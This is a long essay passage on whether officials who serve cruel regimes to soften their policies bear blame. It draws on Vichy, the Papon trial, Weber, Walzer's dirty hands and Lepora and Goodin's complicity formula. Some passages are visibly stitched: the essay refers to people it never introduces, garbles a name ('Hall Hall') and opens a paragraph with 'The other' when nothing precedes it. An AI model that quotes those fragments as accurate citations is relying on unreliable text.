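Marshal Philippe Pétain claimed that his whole government had prevented worse. After France's defeat in June 1940, he led a French state based in the town of Vichy. It governed the unoccupied south, and its police and civil servants also worked in the north under German control. When the High Court in Paris tried him in July and August 1945, he said that he had resisted German demands every day with a dagger at his throat. He had already told the French that he had tried to be their shield when he could no longer be their sword. His defenders later said that the sword had been Charles de Gaulle, who had continued the war from London.

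The court convicted Pétain of treason and sentenced him to death, but asked that the sentence not be carried out. It made this request because he was 89, not because it thought he had protected anyone. De Gaulle changed the sentence to life imprisonment. The trial dealt mainly with the armistice and Pétain's rise to power and spent little time on the Jews, so the verdict did not test whether he had shielded the people in most danger.

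A moderate version of the claim remained respectable for years, partly because of Robert Aron's *Histoire de Vichy* (1954). Robert Paxton, an American historian, did the most to discredit it. The French archives were still largely closed, so he relied heavily on captured German records for *Vichy France* (1972). They showed French ministers repeatedly offering a partnership that Hitler did not much want. Paxton also found that Vichy often acted before Germany demanded anything, and in those cases it was not shielding France from German demands.

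In July 1940 the Vichy government began reviewing everyone who had become French since 1927, and it eventually took citizenship from about 15,000 people, including about 6,000 Jews. In October, without a German order, it barred Jews from much of public life, and the next day it let prefects intern foreign Jews. Its definition of a Jew was in some ways broader than the one the Germans were using in the occupied zone. In *Vichy France and the Jews* (1981), Paxton and Michael Marrus traced this policy through to the deportations. In July 1942 Pierre Laval, the head of government, proposed including children under 16 when Jewish families were deported from the unoccupied zone, although the Germans had not yet asked for them. That summer and fall, French police handed over to the Germans about 10,000 foreign Jews from this zone, where there were no German troops.

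Yet most Jews in France survived. The usual estimates, all approximate, look like this:

| Country | Jews in 1940 | Deported | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 320,000 | 76,000 | 25% |
| Belgium | 66,000 | 25,000 | 40% |
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 107,000 | 75% |

Defenders of Vichy compare France with the Netherlands, where the queen and her ministers had fled and a Nazi civilian governor ruled. But the two countries differed in other ways. France had mountains, remote villages and borders with Spain and Switzerland, while the Netherlands was small, flat and crowded. The Germans did not occupy southern France until November 1942, and the Italians protected Jews in the southeast until September 1943. The SS was stronger in the Netherlands, and the Dutch population registers were unusually thorough.

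Belgium is a more useful comparison. Its government had also gone into exile, so it had no equivalent of Vichy, yet more than half its Jews survived. Over 90 percent of Belgium's Jews were not Belgian citizens. In France, about 40 percent of foreign Jews died, compared with about 12 percent of Jews with French citizenship. So foreign Jews did about as badly in France as the mostly foreign Jews of Belgium did, which is hard to explain if Vichy was protecting everyone.

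This leaves the narrower claim that Vichy gave up foreign Jews to save Jews who were French citizens. Raul Hilberg, whose *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961) is still a standard work, thought this strategy had partly succeeded. Alain Michel, a rabbi and historian, revived the argument in *Vichy et la Shoah* (2012). Laval did persuade the Germans to take foreign Jews first in the summer of 1942, and in August 1943 Vichy refused to strip citizenship from Jews naturalized since 1927. Delay mattered because the Allies landed in Normandy the following June.

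Marrus and Paxton reply that the Germans had only about 3,000 police of their own in occupied France in 1942 and could not have arrested so many people without French help. French officials had also counted the Jews, taken away their livelihoods and stamped their papers, which made them easier to find. In a 2014 article in *The New York Review of Books*, Paxton argued that more Jews would have survived without Vichy's measures. He was partly answering the historian Jacques Semelin, who attributed the high survival rate mainly to the efforts of Jews themselves and to many small favors from neighbors.

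Serge Klarsfeld, who reconstructed the deportation lists name by name, gives the best explanation of why Vichy slowed the deportations, which is that bishops protested. In August 1942 the archbishop of Toulouse, Jules-Géraud Saliège, had a letter read in his churches declaring that the Jews were "our brothers", and other bishops protested too. In early September Laval told the SS that he could not keep delivering Jews on demand. Deportations fell from about 42,000 people in 1942 to about 17,000 in 1943, though rail transport and the course of the war also played a part. Vichy seems to have restrained the Germans most when it was under pressure from people outside the government.

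We cannot know how the occupation would have gone without Vichy, which may have saved some French citizens by bargaining over the order of deportation. But the claim that Vichy acted as a shield is false as a general account of what it did, because it also persecuted people on its own initiative. Even if Vichy did save some citizens, that does not excuse Laval, because the foreign Jews he handed over had not agreed to be sacrificed for others.

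The argument returned to politics in 2019, when Éric Zemmour, a commentator who later ran for president, said on television that Pétain had saved French Jews. Laurent Joly, a historian of the persecution, pointed out in *La falsification de l'Histoire* (2022) that Vichy's police arrested many Jews with French citizenship, including the French-born children of immigrants. Two courts acquitted Zemmour of disputing crimes against humanity, but France's highest court set aside the second acquittal in 2023, and an appeal court fined him in 2025. French law makes such statements a crime, so the fine does not settle the historical question.

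### Papon

Maurice Papon was closer to an ordinary moderating insider than Pétain was. From June 1942 he was secretary general of the prefecture in Bordeaux, where he supervised the office that dealt with Jews. Over two years the prefecture helped send about 1,600 of them to Drancy, the camp outside Paris from which most trains from France to Auschwitz left. He went on to a distinguished career and was budget minister when a newspaper published documents about the deportations in 1981.

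At his trial, which began in October 1997, Papon said that he had stayed to limit the damage, had got about 130 people removed from the lists, and had helped the Resistance. Michel Bergès, a historian who had helped to uncover the documents, had come to believe that Papon's role was smaller than the prosecution claimed, and said so in his testimony. Paxton testified about how much the Germans had depended on French administration. In April 1998 the jury convicted Papon of complicity in crimes against humanity for his part in arrests and detentions, but acquitted him of complicity in murder. He was sentenced to ten years in prison, half of what the prosecutors had requested.

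The jury did not say whether it gave him credit for the people he said he had saved. French juries did not then explain their verdicts, and this one only answered 768 questions with yes or no. The acquittal over the murders is enough to explain the shorter sentence, so the sentence does not show that the jury accepted his claim. The conviction does not prove that he saved nobody, because he could have removed some names from a list and still been guilty of arranging the arrest of the rest.

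In 2002 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, made the state pay half the damages that Papon owed to the victims. It held that French authorities had set up the internment camp near Bordeaux and the prefecture's Jewish office without the Germans directly forcing them to.

The other was a panel of former Resistance members whom Papon had asked in 1981 to judge his wartime conduct. They accepted that he had helped the Resistance from early 1943. But they concluded that he should have resigned in July 1942, at the time of the first deportation he was involved in, because no competent Resistance authority had instructed him to stay.

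## Can accepting guilt for the sake of a better result be the responsible choice?

Papon always insisted that he was innocent. A more candid official might admit that helping with a wrong made him guilty, but say he was still right to help because the result was better. This position sounds more honorable than denying the guilt, and philosophers have argued for a century about whether it makes sense. They have mostly had political leaders in mind, so whether the argument works for the people under them is a separate question.

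### Weber's two ethics

The classic account is *Politics as Vocation* (Weber 1919), which the German sociologist Max Weber gave as a lecture to students in Munich in the revolutionary winter of 1918–19. It distinguishes two ways of judging political action. Someone who follows an ethic of conviction (an "ethic of ultimate ends" in the standard English translation) does what principle requires and leaves the results to God. Someone who follows an ethic of responsibility answers for the foreseeable results of his actions, including those that come about through other people's ordinary failings. Weber's example of conviction is a revolutionary trade unionist who wants to keep the flame of protest burning. He will not care if you show him that his actions will strengthen the reactionaries and leave his own class worse off, and he will blame the world if things go badly.

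Weber thought politicians needed the ethic of responsibility because their decisive tool is violence. People who use violence often have to choose dubious means to reach good ends, and he denied that any ethical theory could determine when the ends justify the means. A politician who accepts this puts his soul at risk, and is responsible for what he turns into. Moltke feared that he had let himself be corrupted in this way.

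Weber did not want civil servants to follow the politician's ethic, which seems to support the moderating insider. By that ethic, an official who resigns on principle and lets a zealot take over her desk looks like the trade unionist, while one who stays looks responsible. For Weber, a civil servant may object to an order he thinks wrong, but if his superior insists, his honor lies in carrying it out conscientiously, "exactly as if the order agreed with his own conviction". Without that discipline, Weber thought, the whole apparatus would fall apart. A political leader's honor lies in taking personal responsibility that he cannot pass to anyone else. On this view, an official who quietly softens a policy fails by both standards, because she neither carries out the order faithfully nor answers publicly for changing it.

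Weber's rule suits ordinary disagreements about taxes or roads, where officials can obey with a clear conscience because someone else will answer for the decision. It is much too strong when the order is to commit atrocities, yet his lecture sets no limit on it. The rule needs a limit because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* explains, the duties of a role depend on more general moral reasons, so graver duties can override them. For example, a therapist owes her patients confidentiality, but not when one of them is planning a murder. Weizsäcker failed over the 6,000 deportees even by Weber's standard, because he never made the objection that a civil servant is supposed to make before obeying.

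Weber suspected that nine out of ten people who boasted of their convictions were windbags. But he also admired some people who refuse to go further. He found it "immensely moving" when a mature person who truly feels responsible for the consequences reaches a point where he says, "Here I stand; I can do no other," the words traditionally attributed to Martin Luther. Weber concluded that the ethic of conviction and the ethic of responsibility complete each other, and that a person with a real calling for politics needs both.

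An official who weighs the consequences and then refuses is not irresponsible in Weber's sense. Hall Hall, who spent months trying to correct the Brexit talking points before she resigned, is much closer to his mature person than to his windbags. Unfortunately, Weber never says when an official should refuse.

### Walzer's leader who orders torture

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a Communist leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently. Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, answers that nobody can. He argues that an act of government can be right in utilitarian terms and still leave the person who does it guilty of a moral wrong.

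In his main example, a politician wins office by promising to end a long colonial war. He goes to the colony's capital to negotiate with the rebels and finds the city in the middle of a bombing campaign. His forces have captured a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, the location of several bombs hidden in apartment buildings and due to go off within twenty-four hours. The politician orders the man tortured, even though he believes that torture is always wrong and said so angrily during his campaign.

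Walzer thinks the politician should do this, but that he commits a moral crime by doing it. He should believe that he is guilty, because he is, and not just feel sad, as a soldier might about killing in a just war. His willingness to bear the guilt is also the only evidence he can give the public that he still holds the principles they elected him for. Walzer writes of the moral politician that "it is by his dirty hands that we know him," because a politician with no morals would pretend that his hands were clean, and a moral man who was not a politician would have refused.

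But guilt is easy to fake, and people who really feel it can put it to bad use. Walzer complains that Weber's tragic hero does what he must with a heavy heart and "himself fixes the price he pays." We may suspect such a man of hypocrisy, or of enjoying his pain. In an extreme case that Arendt described in *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, Himmler taught the killers to turn their pity on themselves, for the horrible things that duty made them watch.

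Walzer therefore prefers the view he finds in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, whose Russian terrorists accept execution as the punishment for killing. He wants people to imagine a penalty that fits a politician's crime, because this makes them look closely at what the crime was, though he does not want politicians hanged. He compares the politician's case to civil disobedience, where someone breaks a law for moral reasons and accepts the punishment. But no court punishes a leader for a wrong that was also the right decision, and the only authority Walzer could think of to do so was a priest.

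Walzer's example is persuasive partly because the alternative is so clear. The bombs exist, the prisoner probably knows where they are, and nothing else will find them in time. Real officials seldom know this much. Walzer admits that politicians commit crimes they only think are necessary, and he does not want them to do so too quickly or too often.

By 2004 he had become far stricter, allowing dirty hands only when a community's survival was at stake, as he believed Britain's was when it began bombing German cities in the Second World War. Hardly any moderating insider could meet that standard. It would also exclude his own original cases, including a milder one in which a good candidate promises a corrupt local boss contracts to build schools in return for votes. The earlier view is more useful here, since most officials who stay are trying to prevent harms much smaller than the end of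 their country.

### If the act was right, what is there to be guilty of?

Many philosophers think Walzer's position contradicts itself. If ordering the torture was right, the politician did nothing wrong and so isn't guilty. Kai Nielsen called dirty hands "a conceptual confusion with unfortunate moral residues". He thought anyone facing two evils should choose the lesser one, and that a decent person who does so will feel guilty afterwards without being guilty.

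Some utilitarians add that guilt is useful. People who feel guilty about breaking a good rule will break it less often, so it is best if leaders feel guilty even when they have done nothing wrong. Walzer replies that this works only on people who don't believe the utilitarian account. A politician who accepts that he is innocent, and that his guilt is merely a helpful habit, will probably stop feeling it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to teach the theory to politicians, but it does not show that the guilt is deserved.

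Bernard Williams gives a better answer. He argued that when two moral claims conflict and we act on the stronger one, the other still has some force. Philosophers call this a moral remainder. In *Politics and Moral Character* (1978), he described an "uncancelled moral disagreeableness" that persists even when a politician has made the right decision. Usually someone still has a justified complaint, such as an ally to whom a minister broke a promise in order to pass an important law.

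Wendt (2026), in *The Conduct of Politics*, turns this into an argument that avoids the contradiction. Moral duties can conflict, and a sufficiently important duty outweighs a lesser one. Suppose you break into a stranger's car because it is the only way to get to a hospital. You were right to do it, but you still owe the owner for the window. There is no contradiction in saying that the act was right on balance and that it wronged the owner, because these are different judgments.

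Wendt's most painful example is Olga Lengyel, a prisoner who worked as a doctor in Auschwitz. The SS killed mothers who had children with them, so she poisoned newborn babies to save the women. "The Germans succeeded in making murderers of us," she wrote. It would be absurd to tell her that she had simply miscalculated, and almost as absurd to tell her that she had no reason to feel guilty because she had chosen correctly.

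The objection still has some force. Stephen de Wijze, a longtime defender of the idea of dirty hands, thinks guilt is a fitting response to a real conflict within morality. Tillyris, in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, quotes him as saying that it is not "a vestige of primitive moral sensibility". Critics who share that view complain that owing compensation is too mild to be what Walzer meant, and they have a point. Walzer said that the leader was guilty of a crime, and it is hard to see how someone can deserve blame for doing what he ought to have done. So the objection probably defeats the claim that the leader is blameworthy for the decision as a whole, but it doesn't defeat the claim that he wronged the prisoner and now owes him something.

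This weaker claim is the one that matters for a moderating insider. Suppose Lösener did protect thousands of half-Jews by helping to write a narrower definition. People with three Jewish grandparents, whom the definition still covered, could have complained that he had helped to take away their rights, and saving the others would not have answered that complaint. In *Do Dirty Handed Public Officials Owe Reparations*, Nick criticizes philosophers for writing at length about how the official ought to feel while treating the victims as an afterthought. Lösener would have owed these victims more than a troubled conscience. He would have owed them at least a truthful record of what he had done to them, and his memoir does not provide one.

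Williams also had a practical reason for wanting reluctant politicians. He thought only people who dislike doing such things are likely to avoid them when they are unnecessary. That seems right, though reluctance wears off with practice, as Newland found when her cynicism began to turn into numbness.

Feeling guilty about an act is also no evidence that it was the best one available, which a true case of dirty hands requires. Even if Weizsäcker had agonized over the 6,000 deportees, he would still have approved their deportation without trying to stop it.

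### The subordinate's hands

Walzer's politician decides on the torture himself, whereas a moderating insider usually works on a policy that someone else chose and that she would have rejected. Her hands can be dirty as well as the leader's, because moral remainder depends on wronging someone, which a person can do under orders. Walzer discusses a subordinate of this kind.

He starts from the custom of loading some of a firing squad's rifles with blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he fired a fatal shot. He thinks the trick is a kindness if the execution is just. Then he imagines a soldier who believes the prisoner is innocent but takes part for some overriding reason. If this soldier's belief is serious, he will know that he is guilty whichever rifle he held, so taking comfort in the blanks would show that he did not seriously believe it.

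Officials in large organizations can find the same comfort without any trick. When a dozen of them initial a document, each can tell herself that her signature wasn't the one that counted. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, who with Gutmann criticized Shultz, calls this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argues that officials remain personally responsible for what they knowingly help to cause. How much blame each should bear is a separate question, but each bears some, however many people were involved.

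Not everyone who contributes to a harm has dirty hands, though. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein studied aid agencies in places such as the refugee camps in the Congo, where armed groups exploited the food and medicine the agencies supplied. Leaving meant abandoning people who were suffering, but staying helped to keep the fighting going. Rubenstein says the agencies' hands are "spattered", because they did not intend the harm and other people inflicted it. An official who runs an ordinary program in a bad government is often in a similar position. Newland's position was different, because she edited the orders themselves and knew what they were for.

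So a subordinate can have a moral remainder, but the leader's justification for acquiring one is harder to apply to her. Walzer's politician asked voters for power, and his office makes him responsible for keeping people in the city alive. If he refuses to order the torture, he may fail in the duty he took on. Nobody has asked a junior lawyer to decide which people a government should harm to spare others. Her duties are to give honest advice and carry out lawful instructions. She can also usually leave, and Walzer thinks most people have a right to avoid positions where they might have to do terrible things.

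The leader's dilemma also ends within a day. He commits one crime, and Walzer thinks one penalty could settle it. An insider faces smaller versions of the same choice every week for years. If she decides in advance to accept guilt, she may stop asking whether each wrong is necessary. Lösener went from arguing about definitions in 1935 to drafting a proposal for mass sterilization.

These differences do not rule out subordinates altogether. *Dirty hands as a ‘weapon of the weak’* (2023) extends the idea from leaders to people with little power, and argues that some everyday resistance gets its strength from deceit, betrayal and complicity. This fits Moltke fairly well, since he could obstruct the war machine only because he worked for it. But he was resisting a murderous dictatorship, and deceit by officials is harder to defend in a democracy.

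### Why secrecy makes it worse

*Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel, 1988) reviews Thompson's book *Political Ethics and Public Office* and sets out its argument about dirty hands. Thompson starts from the fact that officials in a democracy act "for us" and "with others". If citizens know about a wrong and support it, he argues, they share the guilt. They then no longer need a lone leader to suffer for them, and can turn to what they all owe the victims. Thompson thinks the paradox of dirty hands keeps its full force only when officials act in secret, because citizens then have no chance to accept or refuse the guilt.

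This also partly provides the authority that Walzer could not find. A leader who ordered torture could tell the public afterwards and face the voters or a court. Some decisions have to be secret at the time, since suspects would flee if police announced a raid in advance. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (Sagar, 2007) quotes Thompson's remark that this conflict between secrecy and accountability "arises within the idea of the democratic process itself." Thompson's solution is to settle beforehand when secrecy is allowed, limit how long it lasts and open the records later.

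Dobel objects that sharing the guilt so widely lets leaders off too lightly. Some citizens opposed the policy, and others supported it only because they trusted the person promoting it. He thinks Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who used his own credibility to defend the escalation in Vietnam, should carry more of the blame than the people who believed him. Dobel is right, and his objection if anything strengthens the case for openness, because people cannot blame McNamara for decisions they never hear about.

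A more awkward objection is that voters may not want to know. Richard Bellamy, a political theorist, points out that people tolerate the wiretapping of terrorists but prefer not to hear about it. Wendt concludes that as long as voters refuse to face such things, politicians have to be good at hiding them. That may be true of elected leaders, whom voters can still remove if the results are bad, but it does not justify an unelected official who hides what she is doing from the elected leaders as well.

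Thompson's argument applies to covert restraint of an elected president, such as Jeffrey's over the troops in Syria. Jeffrey described it publicly only after the 2020 votes had been cast, and he expressed satisfaction with the policy rather than guilt about the deception. The argument does not condemn every moderating insider who works out of public view. When McMaster argued with Trump in private about Afghanistan, Trump knew what his adviser thought, made the decision and had to defend it. An official who files a dissent leaves a record that investigators can find later. Nor does the argument apply to Moltke, whose government would have killed him for informing the public.

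## How much blame does an official share for a policy they softened?

An official can openly object to a cruel policy, record every objection, and still help carry it out. A court has to convict or acquit her, but blame comes in degrees, and an official who made a policy milder seems to deserve less than one who made it harsher. How much less depends on what makes helping with a wrong blameworthy.

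The most detailed account is *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin, a political philosopher. One of their main cases is the aid agencies that worked in the camps for Rwandan refugees in 1994. They hold that helping with a wrong is wrong in itself, but can still be the right thing to do if nothing else will achieve some greater good. Even then, they think some of the wrong can remain, as a "moral remainder", and they try to say how large it is.

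### Four factors and a formula

Lepora and Goodin distinguish accomplices from people who commit a wrong together. An accomplice makes a secondary contribution that helps, or could help, to cause a wrong that someone else commits. When a gang robs a bank, by contrast, every member is a robber, including the lookout and the getaway driver, and each is fully responsible for the robbery. In a later summary, also titled *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they say that some people who have no effect on the wrong are not accomplices either, such as someone who pardons a crime that is wholly in the past.

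How much blame an official deserves depends partly on how bad the main wrong is. Lepora and Goodin mean the badness of the deed, which can differ from the guilt of the person who did it. Suppose one man forces another to kill a woman by threatening to kill the second man's wife. The killer has done the worse thing, but he acted under duress, so the man who threatened him is more to blame.

An official's blame also depends on how responsible she is for helping. She must have acted voluntarily, and she must have known, or could and should have known, that she was contributing and that the deed was wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but bears no blame for it.

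An official's contribution to a wrong is larger if it could not have happened without her, if she acted close to the final step, or if she helped to plan it. Her contribution can count even if it turns out to be unnecessary, like that of a second assassin who waits in case the first one misses. She is also more to blame the more she shares the wrongdoer's purpose, but for Lepora and Goodin, knowingly helping is enough to make her an accomplice, even if she doesn't want the result.

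They state their formula first in words, as a function of these four factors. It measures blame *pro tanto*, meaning "as far as this goes", before anyone has counted the good that the act may have done. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a guide to the book, gives the version in symbols:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blame for complicity, RF is responsibility, BF is badness, CF is contribution and SP is shared purpose. Responsibility multiplies everything else, so an official who had no choice deserves no blame. Because shared purpose is a separate term, an official who hates the policy can still deserve a good deal of blame.

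Suppose a government orders a ministry lawyer to draft a decree expelling a minority from the capital. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| What the lawyer does | RF | BF | CF | SP | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the decree reluctantly | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Drafts it under a serious threat | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Drafts it eagerly | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.26 |
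| Takes over the drafting and wins exemptions | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.46 |

The reluctant lawyer's score is (1 × 0.9 × 0.4) + (1 × 0.1), or 0.46. In the last row, she has won exemptions for families with children, which makes the decree less bad, but she had to do more of the drafting to get them. These two changes offset each other exactly, so she deserves as much blame as before, even though far fewer people lose their homes.

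That result depends on the numbers, but whatever they are, the formula gives her no special credit for being the one who softened the decree. If an eager colleague fought the exemptions and lost, his blame falls too, because the decree is less bad. Lepora and Goodin can reply that the good she did counts later, when we ask whether she was right to help. It is sensible to keep that question separate from her share of the blame, because otherwise an official could erase her part in the expulsions by pointing to the families she spared.

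A harder problem is that the formula does not multiply shared purpose by badness, so wanting a petty fraud to succeed would add as much blame as wanting a massacre to succeed, unless the score for purpose already reflects the difference. Nobody can measure any of these quantities, so the formula is useful mainly for comparing cases that differ in one or two respects.

### Lösener's two contributions

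Luban uses the four factors, without assigning them numbers, to compare the two lawyers he studied. The main wrongs were the persecution of German Jews in Lösener's case and the German military's war crimes in Moltke's, so badness excuses neither man. Both also knew what they were involved in and stayed voluntarily. Lösener wrote that a civil servant could not leave the Nazi Party without ruining himself and his family. Luban answers that Lösener could have left the Jewish desk, or even the ministry, without facing persecution, although he would have lost his living if he left the ministry. Paul Grüninger, a Swiss border official, did lose his living for letting Jewish refugees into the country.

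The two men differ most in what they contributed. Luban finds that Moltke contributed nothing to the war crimes, because he spent his working life trying to prevent them. But the answer depends on which wrong is being judged. Moltke told his wife he would argue that obeying international law was good for the conduct of the war. He may have chosen this argument only because officers would accept it. But if it was true, his advice helped Germany fight a war that was itself a crime, and so he contributed to that crime, though surely only a little.

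Lösener's contribution is harder to assess because he seems to have both reduced the harm and added to it. Without him, others would have written the Nuremberg Laws, and the laws would have covered more people. But he probably also helped to write the clauses used to persecute people, and Luban thinks it would be "insane" to deny that this is causation, whoever else might have done the work.

The two contributions do not cancel because they bear on different questions. We judge whether Lösener made things better overall by comparing what happened with what would have happened without him, but we establish what he did by looking at the laws Germany adopted and who wrote them. A woman with three Jewish grandparents still lost her citizenship under rules Lösener helped to draft, even if another family kept theirs because of him.

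Lösener's purpose counts partly in his favor, since he took part mainly to limit the damage. But unlike Moltke, who shared no purpose with the Nazis, Lösener had joined the party out of conviction, and he hoped for a Germany in which Jews could live tolerably as second-class citizens. Luban compares such an arrangement to Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the American South.

Luban also considers character, which Lepora and Goodin leave out. He thinks both men were brave and worried seriously about complicity, but that Moltke had a much broader moral imagination. Character matters to what we think of the two men, but it is less clear that it should change how much we blame them for a particular act, because a draft does the same harm whether or not its author was brave.

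### Is taking part enough?

Lepora and Goodin care how much an accomplice contributes, so an official might try to show that she contributed nothing. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz rejects that defense in *Complicity* (2000). One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. So many planes took part that each airman could truthfully say the city would have burned without him. Kutz still holds each airman accountable, because each intentionally took part in destroying the city. Luban explains that, on this view, anyone who intentionally participates in a collective wrong is accountable for it, regardless of the difference she makes. *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson 2013) extends this to anyone who participates knowingly.

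Kutz mainly asks whether someone is accountable at all, while Lepora and Goodin ask how much. They agree that Lösener was complicit, since he intentionally joined in drafting the laws and also affected their content. They disagree about an official whose work could not have had any effect, such as a clerk who countersigns orders after soldiers have carried them out. Lepora and Goodin would not call the clerk an accomplice, though they might blame him for something else. Kutz could still hold the clerk accountable if the clerk meant to do his part.

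Few real officials are as idle as that clerk. Eichmann had asked for the ministry's view, so Weizsäcker's approval of the deportation of 6,000 Jews could have mattered. That possibility is enough for Lepora and Goodin to consider him complicit. Kutz would reach the same verdict without guessing how Eichmann would have reacted to an objection.

Luban points out that Kutz does not discuss people who join a wrongful project to make it less harmful. Kutz allows that those who would prefer parts of the project to fail may deserve a different response. Kutz's principle is therefore a good reason to reject an official's claim that she was never really involved, but it gives little guidance on how much her efforts to soften the policy should reduce her blame.

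### "If I did not do it, someone else would"

Officials who admit taking part often argue that someone else would have done the job if they had refused. Williams's chemist George heard this argument from the older man who offered him a job in weapons research. Glover (1975) examined it at length in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*. He pointed out that if the argument excuses the chemist, it seems to excuse nearly everyone, because somebody will always be willing to run a gas chamber. But Glover judged acts by their consequences, so he could not reject the argument just because its implications are unpleasant.

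Glover first addresses people who say their own part is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each steals one villager's meal. The following week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes only one bean from every bowl, and each bowl holds 100 beans. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken enough from anyone for that person to notice. He concludes that each bandit has caused a hundredth of the total harm. The same reasoning applies to an official who excuses herself by saying that hers was only one signature among many.

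An official may be able to say that a replacement would have done exactly the same work. Some people reply by asking what would happen if everyone refused. Glover thinks this reply fails. He draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question has to include all the relevant facts. If one of those facts is that another qualified person will take the job, asking what would happen if everyone in the official's position refused gives the same answer as asking what would happen if one official did. If we leave that fact out, we may choose something that makes matters worse. Luban objects to Arendt on similar grounds, since he doubts that an official could count on the others leaving too.

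Glover himself replies that people who use the argument usually overlook some of the consequences. A scientist who takes the weapons job gives up the chance to do something more useful. He also makes the research look more respectable to colleagues who value his opinion. Refusing on principle would discredit the research a little and leave him free to campaign against it. Refusals can also encourage further refusals, in what Glover calls a spiral, though it is very hard to predict when one will begin.

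The scientist might plan to work slowly, but not so slowly that he loses the job. Glover warns that this requires constant deception, and that people who deceive their colleagues every day may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere. The scientist may also become disgusted with himself, and Glover thinks people need some self-respect to behave morally at all. Both risks are much greater for an official who obstructs in secret than for one who argues openly.

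Still, Glover admits that such considerations will not always be enough. An unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects would influence hardly anyone by refusing. Some people would say he should refuse anyway, so that he at least takes no part in the harm. Glover suspects that they are confusing judging acts with judging people, since we can admire someone's reasons for refusing and still think the refusal was a mistake. The same distinction applies to officials who stay. Even if staying was the best thing Lösener could do, that would not settle how much blame he deserves for the clauses he wrote.

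Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), objects to judging each act by its separate effects. He imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither made a difference, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. This is a good reply to officials who each say that the others' work would have been enough. It is weaker against an official who says that a replacement would have done the same, because the replacement has not yet done anything.

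Even if someone else was waiting to replace the official, Luban's point about causation still holds, because she did the work and caused the harm. Being replaceable may reduce her blame without removing it. Lepora and Goodin judge how essential a contribution was partly by imagining what would have happened in similar circumstances, so a drafter's contribution would count as less essential if the ministry could easily have replaced her.

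A moderating insider usually makes the stronger claim that her replacement would be worse. If she is right, staying makes a difference, and Glover would have to count it in her favor. But she is claiming that anyone could have done the harmful part of her job and only she would have done the good part. That is possible, but she needs some evidence about who would replace her, and Lösener had little.

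### Many hands

Discussing what one drafter contributed is easier than finding out what each of forty officials did. Thompson argues that this "problem of many hands" makes it difficult to hold anyone morally responsible for what a modern government does. People often blame whoever is at the top, but a minister may know little about what her department did, and the adviser who shaped the decision escapes blame. Others blame the whole organization, which treats an official who objected the same as one who pushed the policy through.

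Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He would ask whether each official helped cause the result, and whether she did so willingly. An official may say that she made no difference, did not know, or had no choice, and each excuse must be judged on the facts of her case. These questions are close to Lepora and Goodin's questions about contribution and responsibility. Under Thompson's approach, an official also cannot avoid responsibility by pointing to her minister, as Weber's rule of obedience might allow.

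Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think people have been too quick to conclude that responsibility gets lost when many people act. In related work, they distinguish an outcome for which nobody is responsible from one where different people are responsible for different features. The second description suits a softened policy well. Trump was responsible for deciding to ban travelers from several countries. The officials who won an exemption for permanent residents deserve credit for that, and those who made the ban easier for courts to accept must answer for doing so, even if they were the same people.

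Officials may also share blame for parts of a policy they didn't write. Collins and de Haan, in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, argue that members of a group bear more blame for each other's contributions when they share intentions, influence one another and know what the others are doing. To soften a policy, a moderating insider usually has to work closely with the people who want it and win their trust, which may make her partly answerable for what they write.

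### Bad and rotten compromises

Winning that trust usually means bargaining. The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit thinks some bargains, which he calls "rotten" compromises, are so bad that nobody should make them, whatever the consequences. *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace* (Margalit, 2006) starts with the Munich agreement of September 1938, which gave Germany the Sudetenland, a mostly ethnic German part of Czechoslovakia.

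Margalit thinks the Munich agreement was rotten because Britain and France made it with Hitler, who rejected the idea of a shared humanity on which morality rests. He doesn't blame Chamberlain's motive, since Chamberlain sincerely wanted peace, or the terms. To explain why the terms weren't at fault, he imagines Walther Rathenau, a respected minister in democratic Germany, asking for the same land on behalf of the Germans who lived there. Rathenau's argument might have been mistaken, but it would have been a moral argument.

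Margalit's later book, *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), gives a broader definition, under which a compromise is rotten if it helps to "establish or maintain regimes of cruelty and humiliation" (quoted in *Commonweal*). The magazine's reviewer complains that this definition hides several ambiguities. For example, Margalit finds compromises with Stalin more acceptable than compromises with Hitler because he thinks Stalin's regime was cruel but did not attack morality itself, though Stalin's victims might not have seen much difference.

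According to Luban, Margalit regards even a compromise with Nazis as bad but not rotten if it saves people from death and humiliation, so he does not forbid it. In 1944, for example, Rudolf Kasztner, a Jewish leader in Budapest, paid the SS to let a train carry nearly 1,700 Jews out of Hungary. In 1955 an Israeli judge said that Kasztner had sold his soul to the devil, because the judge believed he had kept other Jews uninformed about the deportations in return. Israel's Supreme Court overturned most of that judgment in 1958. The ransom itself was at worst a bad compromise, but if Kasztner had also agreed to keep the other victims calm, he would have been helping the regime to kill them.

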